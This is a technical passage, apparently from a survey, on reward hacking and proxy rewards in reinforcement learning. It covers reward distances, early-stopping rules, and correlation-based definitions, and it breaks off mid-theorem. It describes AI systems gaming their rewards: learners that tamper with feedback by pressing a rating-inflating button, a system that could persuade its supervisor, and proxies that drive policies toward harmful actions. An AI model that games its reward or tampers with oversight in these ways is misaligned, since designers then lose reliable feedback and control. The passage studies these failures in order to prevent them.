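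The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as they see its effects. Suppose the dam can move only 10 units between inspections. Starting from an equal division, it reaches 60 and 40, where true utility is 7.78, only slightly lower than at the start. The designers notice that the lower town is getting less water and reward its supply instead, and the dam moves back to 50 and 50. If the dam could move 49.99 units between inspections, utility would drop to zero before anyone looked. The remedy depends on people noticing the omitted attribute in time and on the damage being reversible.

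### Can the system work out which rewards to trust?

Uniform closeness and the omission model both assume something about how the proxy relates to the true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied whether a sufficiently capable learner could do without such assumptions by finding out for itself where the reward it observes is false. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines what the system observes instead. Skalse and colleagues point out that observed and true rewards correspond exactly to proxy and true rewards, and that the model covers faulty reward functions as well as physical tampering with sensors.

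Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. A short argument shows why. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and compare a true reward $R$ with its mirror image $1-R$. Corruption can make the observed rewards identical in the two cases, for example by always showing the same number, so the system behaves identically in both. If its return is $J$ under $R$, it is $1-J$ under the mirror image. Write $M$ and $m$ for the highest and lowest returns that any policy can achieve under $R$. The regrets are then

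$$M-J\quad\text{and}\quad(1-m)-(1-J)=J-m.$$

They add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Choosing $R$ to make $M-m$ as large as possible gives the theorem.

In the two-room environment, where rewards go up to 9, the mirror image is $9-R$. The three policies (stay in A, settle in B, shuttle) then return 7, 5 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 3. A robot that cannot tell which reward is true risks a regret of 2 if it stays in A or settles in B. If it shuttles, its regret is 1 either way, the lowest it can guarantee. More data would not help, because the data are the same whichever reward is true.

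A guarantee is possible again only if something rules out one reward of each such pair. Uniform closeness does so by limiting the size of the corruption. Everitt and colleagues consider richer feedback, in which the system can learn about a state's reward while in another state. Suppose at most $q$ states give false reports and at least $2q+1$ states report on each state. Then at least $q+1$ of the reports on any state are true, so the majority is right. They also show that a quantilizer, which chooses randomly among good options, limits the damage under some assumptions.

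*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) restores a guarantee even when the corruption can be of any size. The system takes one action and asks a supervisor how good another would be, including its long-term consequences. It draws the two actions independently from the same policy. Tampering may add any number to the supervisor's answer, as long as that number doesn't depend on which action the supervisor was asked about.

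Suppose there are two actions, working (which deserves a rating of 1) and pressing a button that adds 10 to every rating (which deserves 0). The system currently chooses each half the time. An ordinary learner asks for a rating of the action it has just taken, so it observes 1 for working and 10 for pressing, and learns to press. A decoupled learner chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, so the button adds 5 on average to both ratings and doesn't change their ranking. It observes an average of 6 for working and 5 for pressing, and learns to work. In experiments in a simulated 3D environment, Uesato and colleagues found that standard algorithms tampered with their feedback, while decoupled algorithms avoided tampering and still performed the task well.

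The assumption about the corruption is strong, and the paper acknowledges that many realistic forms of corruption violate it. For example, a system that persuaded its supervisor to prefer one kind of action would raise some ratings and not others. The method also needs a supervisor who knows the environment well enough to judge long-term consequences.

### States that nobody visits

The derivation of the $2c$ bound uses closeness for only two policies, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$, so the proxy may be wrong by any amount on pairs that neither of them visits. Designers can check part of this after training by examining what the trained policy does. Before training, they don't know which states optimisation will reach, so in practice they need the proxy to be accurate to within $c$ on every pair that some policy could reach, including pairs never visited before. A small average error on recorded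 data does not establish this accuracy on every reachable pair.

When a proxy omits a feature, records from familiar states may not reveal the problem. If the dam has only ever given the upper town between 40 and 60 units and the lower town the rest, true utility has stayed between 7.78 and 7.82, so leaving the lower town out of the proxy looks harmless. True utility collapses when the lower town gets less than one unit, which the records don't cover. To rule this out, the designers need to know that the omitted attribute has a floor, or to impose one. The no-free-lunch theorem implies a wider problem, because without some assumption about the corruption, even a state that the system visits every day may have a false reward.

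*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) allows the proxy to be inaccurate in unfamiliar states. It treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind. For example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, in a world without lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour there, so the chosen proxy gives no evidence about which the designer wanted. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and cautious planning makes it avoid lava. This amounts to a reward-robust process with a narrow margin on dirt and grass and a wide one on lava. The drawback is that the robot may also make a long detour around a harmless puddle if there were no puddles in training.

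## Can the angle between two reward functions tell us when to stop optimising?

Uniform closeness counts differences between rewards that don't affect how policies rank, such as shaping. Several distance measures remove these differences before comparing the rewards. One of them, an angle, also gives a rule for stopping training before the true return can fall.

### Removing the differences that do not matter

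Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It allows rewards to depend on the next state $s'$, and begins by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. This removes potential shaping. Giving state $s$ a potential of 20 lowers the reward for every step out of $s$ by 20, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 20, and the formula subtracts that average. The other two terms cancel the effects of the next state's potential and of added constants.

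EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance ignores the scale of the rewards and runs from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of fully optimising the proxy is at most $16K$ times the product of the true reward's size and the EPIC distance (for returns normalised as here). The factor $K$ is the largest ratio of how often either reward's optimal policy makes a transition to how often the coverage distribution includes it. With uniform coverage of 100 states and 4 actions, $K$ can be as large as 40,000. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance does, but because $K$ can be so large, it will rarely give a useful figure. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a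 similar bound for a related distance.

EPIC distance can miss a bad proxy when the coverage is poorly chosen. Gleave and colleagues tried to break their own measure with a maze reward that matched the true one except near a "mirage" state behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random actions and 0.00005 on those from an expert. A reward learned from labelled examples had a larger distance on the random transitions, 0.036. Yet training on the learned reward gave a true return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward, while training on the mirage reward gave −30.4. The mirage reward's distance was large, at 0.397, only on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

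Skalse and colleagues designed STARC distances to fix two other weaknesses of EPIC. EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically, because it does not remove differences in how reward is distributed among possible next states. Its regret bound also grows with the size of the true reward, and that size can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return.

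The first step in computing a STARC distance, removing shaping and redistribution, is called *canonicalising*. One linear map that does this uses any fixed policy $\pi$ and its value $V^\pi(s)$, the total discounted reward it expects from state $s$:

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]-V^\pi(s).$$

If the two-room robot's fixed policy is always to stay, room A has a value of 4 and room B a value of 16. The true rewards of 2, 0, 8 and 9 become 0, 4, 0 and −5, so crossing to B gains 4 compared with staying, and crossing back loses 5. The shaped rewards of −8, −20, 8 and 19 give the same four numbers. The remaining steps are to divide each set of four numbers by its length, or another measure of size, and measure the distance between the two scaled sets.

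The upper bound on losses given earlier has a lower bound to match. Consider every switch between policies that does not lower the proxy return, and let $W$ be the largest loss of true return in any of them, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true returns. Then

$$L\cdot d(R,\tilde R)\;\le\; W\;\le\; U\cdot d(R,\tilde R),$$

where $L$, like $U$, is a positive constant that does not depend on the rewards. Any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC version closest to it.

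### Why the true return rises and then falls

Achievable occupancies lie in a flat space, and the rewards perpendicular to it are exactly those that shaping can produce. Karwowski and colleagues therefore canonicalise each reward by projecting it onto this space, then measure the angle between the two projections.

Suppose the two-room proxy gives 13 for crossing back from B, where the true reward gives 9.

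| Reward | A, stay | A, cross | B, stay | B, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Proxy | 2 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| True, projected | −1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| Proxy, projected | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before projection, the angle between the two rewards is 10°, because most of their length lies in directions that no policy can affect, and they agree there. After projection, the angle is 67°, a distance of 0.55 on the scale from 0 to 1. The worst switch, from settling in B to a mixture of 1/7 staying in A and 6/7 shuttling, keeps the proxy return at 4 but lowers the true return by 57% of its range.

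If training follows steepest ascent, it always changes the occupancies in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. A robot that starts by choosing each action with probability one half has occupancies that are a mixture of 3/8 staying in A, 1/4 settling in B and 3/8 shuttling. The projected proxy points directly from "stay in A" towards "shuttle", so training moves weight from "stay in A" to "shuttle" until "stay in A" has none left. The path then reaches the edge of the triangle between "settle in B" and "shuttle". It can't continue straight, so it turns by 73° and follows the edge to "shuttle".

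| Point on the path | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.38 | 2.88 |
| Turn at the edge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Shuttle | 4.33 | 3.00 |

A return rises along directions less than 90° from its reward's arrow and falls along directions more than 90° from it. The true reward's arrow is at 67° to the first leg of the path and 141° to the second, so the true return rises along the first leg and falls along the second.

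In larger environments, the path meets one face of the polytope after another and changes direction each time. Following a face can lower the true return only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. That second angle is 17° in the example, far below 67°. The second angle shrinks as training goes on, because the optimiser's remaining directions raise the proxy return less and less. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

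The original proxy, which gives 18 for crossing back, is at 104° to the true reward. The order reverses here, with the true return falling from 2.88 to 2.75 on the first leg and then rising to 3 on the second. So even an angle above 90° does not always mean an overall loss.

### The stopping rule

Suppose designers know only that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most $\theta$, where $\theta$ is no more than 90°. If a training step is at an angle $\varphi$ to the projected proxy, the least favourable reward consistent with this bound is at an angle $\varphi+\theta$ to the step. The step lowers return under that reward if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. Designers can compute $\cos\varphi$ from the proxy alone, by dividing the gain in proxy return by the distance moved and by the length of the projected proxy.

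This argument proves the main theorem of Karwowski and colleagues. Write $M\tilde R$ for the projected proxy. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy gives $\pi'$ a lower return than $\pi$ if and only if

$$\frac{J(\pi',\tilde R)-J(\pi,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi'}-\mu_\pi\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert M\tilde R\rVert.$$

The stopping rule is to check each step of training and stop before the first one that satisfies this inequality. (The paper's pseudocode has the test the wrong way round.) In degrees, training may continue as long as its direction stays within $90°-\theta$ of the projected proxy. For the two-room robot with a bound of 70°, the limit is 20°. The first leg is within this limit but the second, at 73°, is not, so training stops at the turn, where the true return is 3.25, the highest on the path. The second leg would be allowed only if the designers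 knew that the angle between the two reward functions was at most 17°.

Stopping can also reduce the true return. If the true reward for crossing back is 18, the true reward function is at 37° to the same proxy, well within the bound of 70°. The rule still stops at the turn, where the true return is 5.5, although continuing to "shuttle" would raise it to 6. The rule also never reaches "settle in B", which returns 4 when crossing back is worth 9, because it only selects a stopping point on the path set by the proxy.

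The rule guarantees that no step before the stopping point lowers the true return. This holds for any training method, because the theorem compares two policies regardless of how training got from one to the other. Karwowski and colleagues also say that the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return. This is right when training stops at the first turn, but it can fail after an allowed turn, because the next step can lower the return under one possible true reward while still raising the smallest gain since the start of training.

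To consider policies off the optimisation path, they derive a different objective: the proxy return minus a penalty for occupancies that lie to the side of the proxy's direction. Liu and colleagues take a similar worst-case approach when designers know a correlation instead of an angle.

### How often the true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff the system can slip off, trees, and environments with random transitions. In each they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They then trained with increasing optimisation pressure, mostly by weakening a bonus for random behaviour or making a randomised policy favour the better actions more strongly.

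In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return at full optimisation pressure was lower than at some earlier point. Small drops were much more common than large ones. In further experiments, drops tended to be larger when the angle was larger and when the system gave more weight to distant rewards, while the number of states made no clear difference. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because the tested proxies were blends of the true reward and a random one, and people do not choose proxies that way.

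Early stopping prevented every drop when the actual angle was used as its bound. The percentage of true return lost by stopping early varied widely. The figures below are for training with the bonus for randomness, and the other method gave nearly the same results.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
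| Grid with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Individual results of stopping ranged from a loss of all the true return to a gain of 62%. The loss was smaller for small angles, as expected, because a tight bound lets training follow more faces. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a fall in true return matters much more than good performance.

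A more promising use may be to treat the stopping point as a signal to learn more about the true reward. Under this proposal, each time training stops, the designers run an expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement, to get a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle, then resume training. If the evaluations can make the bound as small as necessary, training ends at the best policy under the true reward.

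### What the rule needs to know

The guarantee depends on the designers' bound $\theta$. If they set it too high, they lose return unnecessarily, and if they set it too low, the true return may fall as far as it would without the rule. The angle can be difficult to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, which corresponds to an angle of 53°. The correct distance was 0, so designers who took 53° as their bound would stop much too early, although the estimates did rank the test rewards in the expected order.

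The rule also requires knowing the environment's dynamics. The exact projection uses every transition probability and takes too much computation when there are many states. Estimating occupancies by running the policy works in larger environments, but can be slow and noisy.

A small angle does not by itself make full optimisation safe, because the constant $U$ depends on the environment. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the system must wait a very long time after reaching the final goal before it can try again. The proxy also rewards an intermediate goal, at one twentieth of the final goal's reward. This barely changes the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but staying at the intermediate goal now earns more proxy reward on average than pursuing the final one. Early stopping is meant for such cases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*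 (2026) supports the general idea with a different model, in which even a crude proxy can improve on present conditions if the system's capabilities are limited enough. Its theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it from the proxy.

John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in the comments on a summary of the paper that Karwowski and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that stop being even roughly right in new circumstances, whereas a bound on the angle assumes a proxy that is roughly right overall. He gave the example of the British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors largely agreed, and replied that the angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, while ordinary behaviour visits only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore be close on the pairs visited in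 practice and still have a large angle between them.

The two-room proxy is an example of this. A robot that has never crossed back from B has only visited state-action pairs on which the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly, yet the angle between them is 67°. Because the angle does not depend on a base policy, it reflects the flaw even if the robot has never crossed back. But the designers can't calculate the angle without knowing something about the true reward for crossing back. They need to know less to measure a correlation under a base policy, because they can estimate it from the states and actions that policy visits.

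## What does it mean for a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy?

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation between a proxy and the true reward under a base policy to define which reward functions count as proxies and when optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking.

Write $\pi_0$ for the base policy. Under the first definition (Definition 4.1 in their paper), $\tilde R$ is an *r-correlated proxy* for $R$ if $r$ is above zero and

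$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\right)\left(\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right)\right]=r.$$

The average runs over the base policy's occupancy measure, which weights each state-action pair by the discounted time the base policy spends on it, so pairs it never visits don't count. Each bracket measures how many standard deviations a reward is above or below its average under the base policy. It subtracts the base policy's return, which equals the average reward because returns here are normalised, and divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward under the same measure. The product of the two brackets is positive when both rewards are on the same side of their averages and negative when they are on opposite sides. The average of this product is the Pearson correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

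Adding a constant to either reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* notes of Pearson correlation in general. In the highway example, it therefore doesn't matter that the proxy is in metres per second while the true reward depends on minutes of commuting. The correlation is defined only if both rewards vary. If the robot in the two-room example always stays in A, it visits only one state-action pair, so both standard deviations are zero and $r$ is undefined.

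The second definition (4.2) says that an r-correlated proxy is hackable relative to the base policy if some policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy has

$$J(\tilde\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R).$$

A proxy can be hackable even if it correlates perfectly with the true reward under the base policy. Suppose the robot in the two-room example follows a base policy of tossing a coin at every step in A and staying in B once there. It spends a third of its discounted time on each of three state-action pairs, with true rewards of 2, 0 and 8. The original proxy, which gives 18 for crossing back from B to A, agrees with the true reward on all three pairs, so $r=1$. But the best policy for this proxy is to shuttle between the rooms, which has a true return of 3, lower than the base policy's 10/3.

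### Why the base policy appears twice

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) begins by noting that the usual informal description of reward hacking leaves unclear what makes a reward function sensible to optimise and how badly the resulting policy must perform.

Laidlaw uses the base policy to represent the behaviour on which the proxy was based. A designer who wrote the proxy by hand had some typical behaviour in mind, and a learned proxy came from data that some policy generated. The correlation measures how well the proxy tracks the true reward on that behaviour, but not whether the designer considered a wide enough range of behaviour.

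The base policy also sets the minimum that the optimised policy should match. Designers optimise a proxy because they hope to improve on the base policy, and if the result is worse, they would have done better not to optimise.

### An example with three actions

An environment with one state and three actions is enough to illustrate the definitions. Every step is the same choice, so an action's occupancy is the probability that the policy picks it.

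| Action | Probability under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49995 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49995 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 2 | −20 |

The base policy has a proxy return of 0.0002 and a true return of −0.002. The variances of the proxy and true rewards are 1.0003 and 1.0399, and their covariance is 0.9959, so

$$r=\frac{0.9959}{\sqrt{1.0003\times1.0399}}\approx0.976.$$

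The policy with the highest proxy return always takes C, which gives a proxy return of 2 and a true return of −20. This true return is far below −0.002, so the proxy is hackable relative to the base policy, even though most people would consider it an excellent proxy.

The earlier conditions would have revealed the problem. Uniform closeness must allow an error of 22, because the two rewards differ by that much for C. The resulting bound on the loss is 44, which is uninformative because the best and worst true returns are only 21 apart. The angle between the two reward functions is 134°. With a single state, shaping can only add a constant, so projecting a reward means subtracting its plain average over the three actions. The cosine of the angle, −0.70, is therefore the correlation under a base policy that takes all three actions equally often. In this environment, the angle and the correlation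 differ only in how they weight the actions.

If the base policy takes C with probability $p$ and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B, the covariance is $(1-p)(1-40p)$, so it depends strongly on these weights.

| Probability of C | Correlation | True return of the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | −0.2 |
| 0.025 | 0 | −0.5 |
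| 1/3 | −0.70 | −6.67 |

If the base policy takes C more often than one time in 40, the correlation is negative and the same function no longer counts as a proxy. So we can't call a reward function "correlated" without naming the base policy. The definition requires only that the correlation be positive, so proxies with $r=0.26$ and $r=0.98$ both qualify. The value of $r$ affects only how strong a result we can prove about the proxy.

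### Rewards learned from data

Many proxies are models fitted to examples of the true reward. The usual measure of fit is the mean squared error, the average of $(\tilde R-R)^2$ over the data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.8 that if the data come from the base policy and the error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon<1$ of the true reward's variance, then the learned reward is an r-correlated proxy with $r\ge1-\varepsilon$.

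The proof is short and in fact gives slightly more. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of the proxy divided by that of the true reward. The variance of the error $\tilde R-R$ is at most its mean squared value, so

$$\sigma_R^2\,(k^2+1-2kr)\le\varepsilon\,\sigma_R^2.$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r\;\ge\;\frac12\left(k+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{k}\right)\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The last step holds because the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. With $\varepsilon=0.19$, for example, the bound rises from 0.81 to 0.9. No better bound is possible from the error alone, because a model that predicts the average true reward given its inputs has $k^2=1-\varepsilon$ and a correlation of exactly $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$.

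In the three-action example, the proxy is wrong only about C, by 22, so its mean squared error is 0.0001 × 22², or 0.0484. This is 4.7% of the true reward's variance, and $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ is 0.976, which matches the actual correlation to three decimals. The proxy could easily be a learned reward that passed its accuracy test, yet optimising it would still lead to the worst action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where optimisation shifts the model towards answers that were rare or absent in the training data, so accuracy on that data does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

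The lemma measures error against the variance of the true reward. If the base policy does almost the same thing all the time, the true reward hardly varies, and an error that is small in absolute terms may still exceed that variance. In that case, the lemma does not guarantee any correlation.

It also assumes numerical labels, whereas people more often train reward models on comparisons. In the usual model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use, the probability that a person prefers one course of events to another depends only on the difference between their returns. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, the data therefore can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all the answers to that prompt. A reward model could rank all the answers to each prompt correctly and still have a large mean squared error and a poor correlation with the true reward because this constant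 varies from prompt to prompt, even though it doesn't affect which answer is best.

### Correlated but hackable, and the reverse

Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the three-action proxy is hackable because switching from always taking A to always taking C raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 1 to −20. Almost every correlated proxy is hackable in this sense, since they proved that only equivalent or trivial rewards are unhackable when all stochastic policies are available. Correlation is a much weaker requirement, so a designer can hope to meet it.

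But unhackability does not imply correlation either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the definition from rewards to environment models, describes this kind of safety as ordinal and global because it concerns only the order of policies and covers the entire policy set. Correlation depends on the sizes of individual rewards, and only on those that the base policy encounters. Potential shaping changes those sizes without changing the order of policies, so it can remove the correlation between an unhackable proxy and the true reward.

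For example, suppose room B has a potential of 20, room A has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is one half. Shaping then adds 10 to the reward for crossing from A into B, subtracts 10 for each step of staying in B, and subtracts 20 for crossing back to A.

| Reward | A, stay | A, cross | B, stay | B, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Shaped proxy | 2 | 10 | −2 | −11 |

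The robot starts in A, whose potential is zero, so every policy has the same return under the proxy as under the true reward, and optimising one is as good as optimising the other. Yet under the coin-tossing base policy, which visits the first three pairs equally often, the correlation is −0.89. The proxy adds a bonus when the robot reaches B, then makes small deductions while the robot stays there. The bonus and deductions cancel in the return, but the correlation compares rewards one step at a time, and at each of these steps the proxy differs from the true reward.

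Any potential above about 8.7 for room B makes this correlation negative. As the potential grows, the shaping term dominates the original reward and $r$ approaches −0.96. A large negative potential moves $r$ towards 0.96 instead. Definition 4.1 therefore excludes some reward functions that are harmless to optimise.

Correlating the total returns of whole episodes, rather than single rewards, avoids the problem if every episode starts in the same state and runs indefinitely with discounting, because shaping then shifts all the returns by the same constant. With random starting states, the shift depends on where the episode began, and sufficiently strong shaping can drive the correlation to either extreme. Gleave and colleagues tested an episode-based measure as a baseline for their own, comparing a reward with a shaped version of itself in a simple task where a point moves along a line towards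 the origin. The correct distance was 0, but the episode-based measure gave 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37.

The more reliable fix is to remove the shaping before measuring the correlation, as EPIC does. The problem may be small in practice, because designers who add a shaping term to speed up training know what they added and can leave it out when they check the correlation. It deserves more attention for learned rewards, where offsets can arise unintentionally.

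Unhackability and correlation both treat the two rewards symmetrically, but Definition 4.2 does not, because it considers only policies that are optimal for the proxy. Suppose we swap the two rewards in the three-action example, so that the proxy gives −20 for C and the true reward gives 2. The correlation is still 0.976 and the pair is still hackable. But the proxy's best policy is now to take A every time, which has a true return of 1, compared with 0.0002 for the base policy. Optimising the proxy misses the best action, C, but still improves on the base policy. This is therefore not reward hacking under Definition 4.2, which seems right for a proxy that errs on the side of caution.

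Definition 4.1 also excludes constant rewards, which are unhackable with every true reward, because they have no variance.

Despite these differences, the older definition gives most of Definition 4.2 if the policy set is restricted to two members, the base policy and a policy that is optimal for the proxy. Definition 4.2 also requires that the proxy was reasonable to begin with. The impossibility theorem no longer applies to a set of only two policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this two-policy version in their work on repairing proxies. They have people compare runs of a proxy-trained policy with runs of a base policy, and use the comparisons to correct the proxy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy trained on the corrected proxy has at least the base policy's true return, and from this they conclude that there is no hacking under either definition.

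### How good a threshold is the base policy?

Changing only the base policy can change whether a proxy is hackable. Suppose the two-room robot crosses from A with probability $q$ at each step, instead of one half, and settles in B as before. The original proxy still agrees with the true reward on every pair the robot visits, so $r$ is still 1, and shuttling is still the proxy's best policy. The base policy's true return is $(2+6q)/(1+q)$. At $q=1/2$ this is 3.33, and the proxy is hackable because shuttling returns only 3. At $q=1/4$ it is 2.8, which is less than 3, so the proxy is not hackable. In both cases, optimising the proxy makes the robot shuttle, when it could get a true return of 4 by settling in B.

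A poor base policy thus makes the test easy to pass, though how easy depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that acts at random in Minecraft, a computer game where players build cities out of blocks. This agent would hardly affect the world, so doing better than it means roughly that the trained policy does no harm. In other environments, random actions might be disastrous, and a policy could do better than a random agent while still causing a great deal of damage.

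They also mention Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for agents that can hand any decision back to a person, which sets the standard at the expected performance of an agent that always hands decisions back. This amounts to using the person's own behaviour as the base policy. It gives the threshold a clear meaning, which the threshold lacks when the base policy is a randomly initialised neural network.

Pass-or-fail thresholds don't measure how badly a policy fails, but it is easy to report a score as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale true returns so that the base policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. On this scale, always taking C in the three-action example scores about −20, while a policy that does worse than the base policy by a hundredth of the possible gain scores −0.01, though both fail under Definition 4.2.

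A second complaint concerns policies that get worse during optimisation but stay better than the base policy. In the example with three actions, suppose a system draws $n$ actions from the base policy, without any training, and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. This method, called best-of-$n$ sampling, is common with language models, where the system draws $n$ answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

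| Number of draws | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.002 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.977 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | −12.27 |

With a few draws, the system nearly always finds an A and avoids B, which improves the true return, but with more draws it becomes increasingly likely to find a C. The true return peaks at nine draws and falls below the base policy's at 489. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define hacking as a decline in the true reward beyond some level of optimisation while the proxy reward keeps rising, so hacking starts at the peak. They prove that for best-of-$n$ and a broad class of similar methods, under assumptions about the distribution of proxy scores, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If the standard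 is instead the base policy's return, 10 to 488 draws are still acceptable, even though every draw after the ninth lowers the true return.

In this example the two standards agree about the end point, since full optimisation leads to always taking C, whose true reward is −20. They disagree if the true reward for C is 0.5 instead. The true return then climbs almost to 1 and later declines towards 0.5, which Khalaf and colleagues would call hacking. Under Definition 4.2 the proxy is not hackable, because the true return stays above that of the base policy, which is close to zero.

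Laidlaw argues for tolerating such a decline because a proxy will rarely lead to the very best policy, so under a definition that required the best policy, almost every case would count as hacking. A system that ends at 0.5 has still gained half a point from the proxy. This argument is persuasive when the only alternative to optimising is to keep the base policy, but less so when designers can choose how far to optimise, because they can also stop at the peak. For choosing $n$, the peak is what matters. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together before the true return suddenly collapsed, so a policy that is past its peak but still above the base may not stay above it for long.

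The base policy that best tests a proxy may set a poor standard for judging the result. If the base policy takes A, B and C equally often, the correlation of −0.70 reveals the proxy's flaw, but the policy's own true return is −6.67, which almost any sensible policy would beat. A base policy that never takes C sets a higher standard, a true return of 0, but the correlation under it is perfect and so doesn't reveal the flaw. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced their usual base policies with randomly initialised ones, their method repaired proxies about as well as before. They attributed this to the base policy's coverage of states and actions mattering more than its performance. However, a guarantee of doing no worse than a random policy is weak. Designers could in principle test the proxy under one policy and judge the result against another, but the lower bound on true reward that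 Laidlaw and colleagues prove uses a single base policy for both.

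## What does the correlation guarantee about the true reward?

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is measured under the base policy, but training produces a different policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation still gives a lower bound on the new policy's true return, provided that the new policy stays close enough to the base policy.

To measure how far it has moved, they use the *density ratio*, which compares how much discounted time the two policies spend on a state-action pair:

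$$w(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

A ratio of 3 means that the new policy spends three times as much of its time there as the base policy does. Averaged under the base policy, the ratio is always 1, because the new policy's occupancies add up to 1. The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the ratio around that average:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[w]-1.$$

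The second form shows why χ² can become very large. If the new policy spends all its time on a pair where the base policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time, $w$ is 10,000 there and χ² is 9,999.

In the two-room example, the coin-tossing base policy spends a third of its time on each of three pairs: staying in A, crossing from A, and staying in B. A robot that crosses at once and settles in B has ratios of 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so χ² is 0.5. A robot that never leaves A has ratios of 3, 0 and 0, so χ² is 2. A robot that shuttles between the rooms has an infinite χ², because the base policy never crosses from B back to A.

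### The lower bound and its proof

Write $\tilde g$ for the proxy's normalised gain and $g$ for the true reward's:

$$\tilde g=\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}},\qquad g=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}.$$

Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* states that if $\tilde R$ is an r-correlated proxy for $R$, then every policy with a finite χ² satisfies

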